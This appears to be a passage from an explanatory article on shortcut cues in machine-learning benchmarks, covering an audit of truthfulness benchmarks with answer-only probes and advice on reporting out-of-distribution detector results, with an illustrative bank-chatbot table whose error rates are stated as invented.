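Such shortcuts can make a model fail on other data. When the researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on the original abstracts, its F1 was at least 0.995 on abstracts from the same sets. Its F1 was 0.333 on four benchmarks without the formatting difference, because it gave every text the same label. Standardising the training texts raised the F1 on those benchmarks to 0.652.

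Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited benchmarks of truthfulness. One, TruthfulQA, gives a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. Their probe used six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations, and had no access to the questions. It identified correct answers with an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the AUROC was 0.973, largely because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

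Negation was the strongest cue in TruthfulQA, but it isn't purely a surface feature there because, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, the right response to a misconception is often "no". They still consider it a flaw in a general test of truthfulness that so much of the answer can be inferred without the question.

They repaired the benchmark by repeatedly removing the pair that most helped the probe, then restoring any pairs that didn't push the probe's AUROC above a set limit. The probe's AUROC was 0.528 on the remaining 476 pairs, but still 0.715 on random sets of 476 pairs.

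Another test used 131 newly written questions with the cues reversed, so that the *false* answers were longer and contained the hedging and negation typical of true ones. The six-feature probe got every question wrong. A classifier based on the language model Llama-3.2-3B was right 27% of the time after training on the full benchmark and 45% after training on the repaired one. Training on a random set of the same size gave 24%, so the improvement came from removing the cues, but 45% was still below chance.

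A low probe score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues warn that richer features might reveal others, and that a probe given only the answers can miss cues that depend on both the question and the answer.

### What to report

A report on an OOD detector should begin with the task and the reference data. For the bank, this means listing the supported services, describing where the reference requests came from, and stating that they are in formal English. A reader can then tell that slang is a surface shift and a request for bonds is a semantic one.

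Researchers should decide whether high or low scores are suspicious before they see the results. Saghir's distance score, for example, ranked hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones. If researchers reverse a score whenever that improves the result, they will never report an AUROC below 0.5. With 100 inputs in each group, a completely random score would then appear to have an AUROC of about 0.53 on average.

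The results should include a separate AUROC for each group of the crossed test, along with the number of inputs, because estimates from small groups are imprecise. With 100 requests in each group, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.04, so the surface detector's 0.56 on formal unsupported requests could easily be luck. With 1,000 in each, the standard error is about 0.013.

The groups meant to differ only in meaning should match in length, punctuation, politeness and everything else the researchers can measure. A surface probe can check this. If it separates supported from unsupported formal requests with an AUROC well above 0.5, the detector may be using the same cues, and the requests need rewriting or pruning.

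Finally, the report should include the model's error rate in each group, because detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting failures are different goals. The table below compares these error rates with the alarm rates of the bank's surface detector, using a threshold that flags 5% of reference requests. The error rates are invented, and the alarm rates follow from the earlier AUROCs if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. An error on an unsupported request means the chatbot tries to carry it out instead of declining.

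| Requests | AUROC against the reference | Flagged | Chatbot's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, formal | (reference) | 5% | 3% |
| Supported, slang | 0.95 | 75% | 4% |
| Unsupported, formal | 0.56 | 8% | 60% |
| Unsupported, slang | 0.97 | 84% | 65% |

The detector would send three quarters of the supported slang requests to staff, although the chatbot handles 96% of them correctly. It would let through 92% of the formal requests for unsupported services, and the chatbot gets most of those wrong.
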